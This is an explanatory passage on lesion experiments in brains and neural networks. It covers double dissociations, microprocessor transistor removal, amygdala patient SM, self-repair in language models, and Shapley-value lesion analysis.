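Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words. Removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete words, because their richer patterns relied more on the clean-up. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but to different degrees. Plaut found that random damage to either pathway could sometimes impair either kind of word more, so a single damaged network or patient can give a misleading picture of what a pathway does.

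Bullinaria thinks the dispute is largely about what to call a module, since the two sets of connections do different jobs. Bullinaria also warns that single units in small networks can act as modules, so removing them can produce double dissociations by accident. To detect this, Bullinaria divides the input that an output unit receives from each hidden unit by the total input to that output unit. In a network with 30 hidden units, many of these ratios were much greater than 1, so losing one hidden unit could reverse an answer, but with 100 hidden units, very few were above 1.

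Chater and Ganis (1991) went further and argued that even when a system does consist of modules, double dissociations can be entirely misleading about what the modules are.

Davies defends the use of double dissociations, arguing that neuropsychologists do not treat them as proof. Like other scientists, they look for the best explanation of all the evidence, and Plaut's network adds one more explanation to compare. On this view, KF's case was valuable because it contradicted the leading theory of memory, whether or not it established exactly which modules exist.

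Chater makes a similar point about single dissociations, which can count against every model that fails to reproduce them. For example, the patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Bullinaria's reading networks, which handle all words by one route, reproduce the opposite problem when damaged, but not WB's. Lesions in neural networks are likewise most informative when two accounts of the network predict different results.

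### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers fully understand. They used a simulation of the 3,510 transistors in the processor of an early Atari games console. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

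| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |
| One or two games stopped | 385 |

Each of the 385 transistors belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, which some games happened to need while starting and others did not. A researcher who did not know how the chip worked might wrongly conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording expected that the results would not generalise to other games. They also tried several other methods, including measuring what each transistor responded to, which found plenty of structure but did not reveal how the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

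Jonas and Kording largely accept the objection that a neuropsychologist would not use whole games as tasks, and say the lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also agree with the objection that brains differ greatly from processors, but point out that the chip should be easier to study because it is small, has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment. They accept that larger lesions, such as removing the whole graphics chip, might show roughly where functions are, but they do not regard knowing the location as understanding.

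Their experiment is strong evidence against naming a part after whichever task fails without it. It is weaker evidence against lesions that test a specific hypothesis, because they did not test one. Image classes can mislead in the same way as games. If removing a channel mainly impairs recognition of the class "bedroom", the channel may detect beds or a texture common on bedding.

### A patient who did not look at the eyes

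SM, a patient with rare damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain, had trouble recognising fear in faces. In *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage*, Adolphs, Gosselin and colleagues (2005) used Bubbles to find which parts of a face SM relied on when judging emotions. Unlike people without the damage, SM made little use of the eyes. Eye-movement recordings showed that this was because SM did not spontaneously look at the eyes when viewing faces freely. Before these results, the obvious inference from SM's impairment was that the amygdala recognises fear.

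This was true for every expression, but it mattered most for fear because the eyes are the most important feature for recognising it. When the researchers told SM to look at the eyes, her recognition of fear became entirely normal.

The rest of SM's brain could therefore recognise fear once it received the right information. The damage had impaired the earlier step of directing her gaze.

Evidence from monkeys supports this account. In *Amygdala lesions in rhesus macaques decrease attention to threat*, monkeys with amygdala lesions still looked at the eyes more than at other features, but their preference was much weaker than normal. However, *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that half of the known patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally. Some people therefore do not seem to need the amygdala to recognise fear, and SM's case alone cannot establish what the amygdala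 does in people generally.

A similar experiment is possible on a network that first selects part of a picture and then examines it closely. Suppose removing a unit makes the network fail to recognise fear. The experimenter can give the damaged network a close-up of the eyes. If the network then recognises fear, the unit probably helped to select the eyes and was not needed to interpret them.

### When other parts make up for the loss

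A unit can also matter even if removing it has little effect. A language model's heads and blocks add their outputs to a running total, from which the model calculates a score for every possible next word. The *direct effect* of a head or block is what it adds to the score when all the others are held at their normal outputs. Its *total effect* also includes the changes its removal causes in later heads and blocks.

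Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, changes later in the model have made up for the other 0.3. This compensation is called *self-repair*.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had found self-repair in a language model with seven billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output for other prompts. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more, and some late blocks that normally lower the score of the most likely word lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, to which earlier researchers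 had attributed self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads in several models and found that it was partial and varied greatly from word to word. Possibly 30% of it came from a step that involves no other head or neuron. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions grow:

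change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

S and S′ are the sizes before and after the lesion. If S/S′ is 1.02, the original score is 15 and the head's direct effect was 0.5, then the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Removing several heads can also have little effect. When GPT-2 small names which of two people receives something, three heads help write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads make up for most of the loss. Removing all 11 together caused 1.9 times the total damage from removing each one alone.

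Gong and colleagues describe the eight heads as dormant backups that start to matter when the first three fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair has a different cause. Suppose one unit adds 5 to a score and a second unit, responding to the first, subtracts 2, for a total of 3. If the first unit is removed, the second stops subtracting, so the score falls to 0, a drop of 3 instead of 5. This looks like partial repair, although nothing has taken over the first unit's job.

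To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues used four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then adjusted these neurons' outputs in steps, from their normal values to their values for the opposite kind of statement, and measured how much other parts contributed. A reserve that switches on after a failure should contribute about the same until the signal becomes too weak, and then contribute more. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

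contribution = a + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal (+1 is normal, 0 is absent and −1 is reversed), and a and γ are constants. A counterweight has a negative γ. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with a median error of 9% of each part's range.

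Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the name task. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights, so "dormant" is a doubtful description of at least some of the backups. Gong and colleagues showed that, after the first three heads were removed, holding the backups at their normal outputs sharply reduced the correct name's lead. This confirms that changes in the backups produce the repair, but it fits either explanation, because a counterweight held at its normal output keeps pulling the score down. Removing a backup from the intact model is a more informative test. The score should stay the same if the backup is dormant and rise if it is a counterweight.

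Both processes may occur in one model. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve earlier words, one after another. The backup heads then contributed more, while other heads that had been suppressing the copied word almost stopped doing so. But compensation is not universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the parts that language models use to represent whether something is alive and found no strong, compact replacement circuit, although its search could have missed a backup spread over many parts.

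### Removing units in combination

Single lesions can fail to reveal the role of units that can substitute for each other. Suppose a network works only if unit 1 and at least one of units 2 and 3 are intact. Its score is 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't. Removing unit 1 alone lowers the score by 1. Removing unit 2 or unit 3 alone has no effect, so single lesions suggest that neither does anything.

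Now remove all three units one at a time, in every possible order, and note which removal stops the network:

| Order of removal | Removal that stops the network |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Unit 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | Unit 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Unit 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Unit 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Unit 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Unit 2 |

Removing unit 1 stops the network in four of the six orders, and removing unit 2 or unit 3 stops it in one each. Their Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 1, the score of the intact network. The losses from single lesions also add up to 1 here, but only because removing unit 1 alone loses the whole score and removing either of the others alone loses nothing.

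Keinan and colleagues introduced this use of Shapley values for lesions in 2004. In 2022, Fakhar and Hilgetag exhaustively lesioned a small network that played an arcade game. They found that removing one element at a time gave biased results, and that removing several together corrected the bias.

As with the bicycle wheels, Shapley values leave out how the units work together. A network in which the three units simply add 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 to the score would have the same values, but the joint lesion distinguishes the two networks:

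interaction = loss from removing both − loss from removing unit 2 − loss from removing unit 3

This is 1 in the first network, where either unit can replace the other, and 0 in the additive one. A function that many units can perform can also look unimportant. If unit 1 needed any one of nine interchangeable units instead of two, each of the nine would have a value of only 1/90, although the network would fail if all nine were removed.

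The main drawback is the amount of computation. Three units have 8 possible combinations of intact and removed units, 20 have about a million, and the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers therefore sample random orders. With 1,000 orders, 144 heads require 144,000 lesioned versions of the model, each of which must complete every test sentence. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of each value is at most 0.016. Most of these versions lack many heads at once, so they may behave in ways that reveal little about the intact model, much as a network may respond strangely to a heavily masked picture.

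A researcher who already knows some of the important parts can use a method that needs less computation. Gong and colleagues remove the known parts and measure how much more damage each remaining part's removal now causes than it did in the intact model. In the three-unit network, removing unit 2 raises the loss caused by removing unit 3 from 0 to 1. On GPT-2 small, the method takes 284 evaluations of the model. It ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the researchers instead started by removing three other heads with similar overall effects, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method had found backups for the original heads in particular.

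### Evidence that supports a claim about function

Researchers can test a unit by restoring only its normal output while the rest of the network processes an input that makes the network fail. If the correct answer returns, that output contains enough information to correct the failure. This is a better test than putting a removed unit back, which always restores a network with fixed weights and so proves nothing new by itself.

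We can try this on the vernier observer, which has one unit for the height of the left line and another for the height of the right. If we show the level picture but give the right unit the output it has for the raised picture, the observer answers "raised". Doing the same with the left unit changes nothing, because its output is −1 for both pictures.

Another test is to replace the unit. Jonas and Kording suggest that we understand a part when we can describe its inputs and outputs well enough to build a substitute. Replacing the right unit with a rule that outputs 1 when the right line is up and −1 when it is down brings the observer's accuracy back up from 50% to 98%. For the left unit, the constant −1 is enough with these two pictures.

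If the left unit really measures the left line's height, the constant should fail as soon as that line moves. We can predict exactly how by adding a picture in which both lines are one pixel higher, which is still level:

| Left line | Right line | Correct answer | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, left unit fixed at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Up | Raised | 98% | 98% |
| Down | Down | Level | 98% | 98% |
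| Up | Up | Level | 98% | 2% |

With the left unit fixed, the observer should call the new picture "raised" almost every time. We would not expect this particular mistake if the unit merely kept the total near the criterion. Such a prediction is most convincing if the experimenter writes it down before running the test, along with a task that the lesion should not affect.
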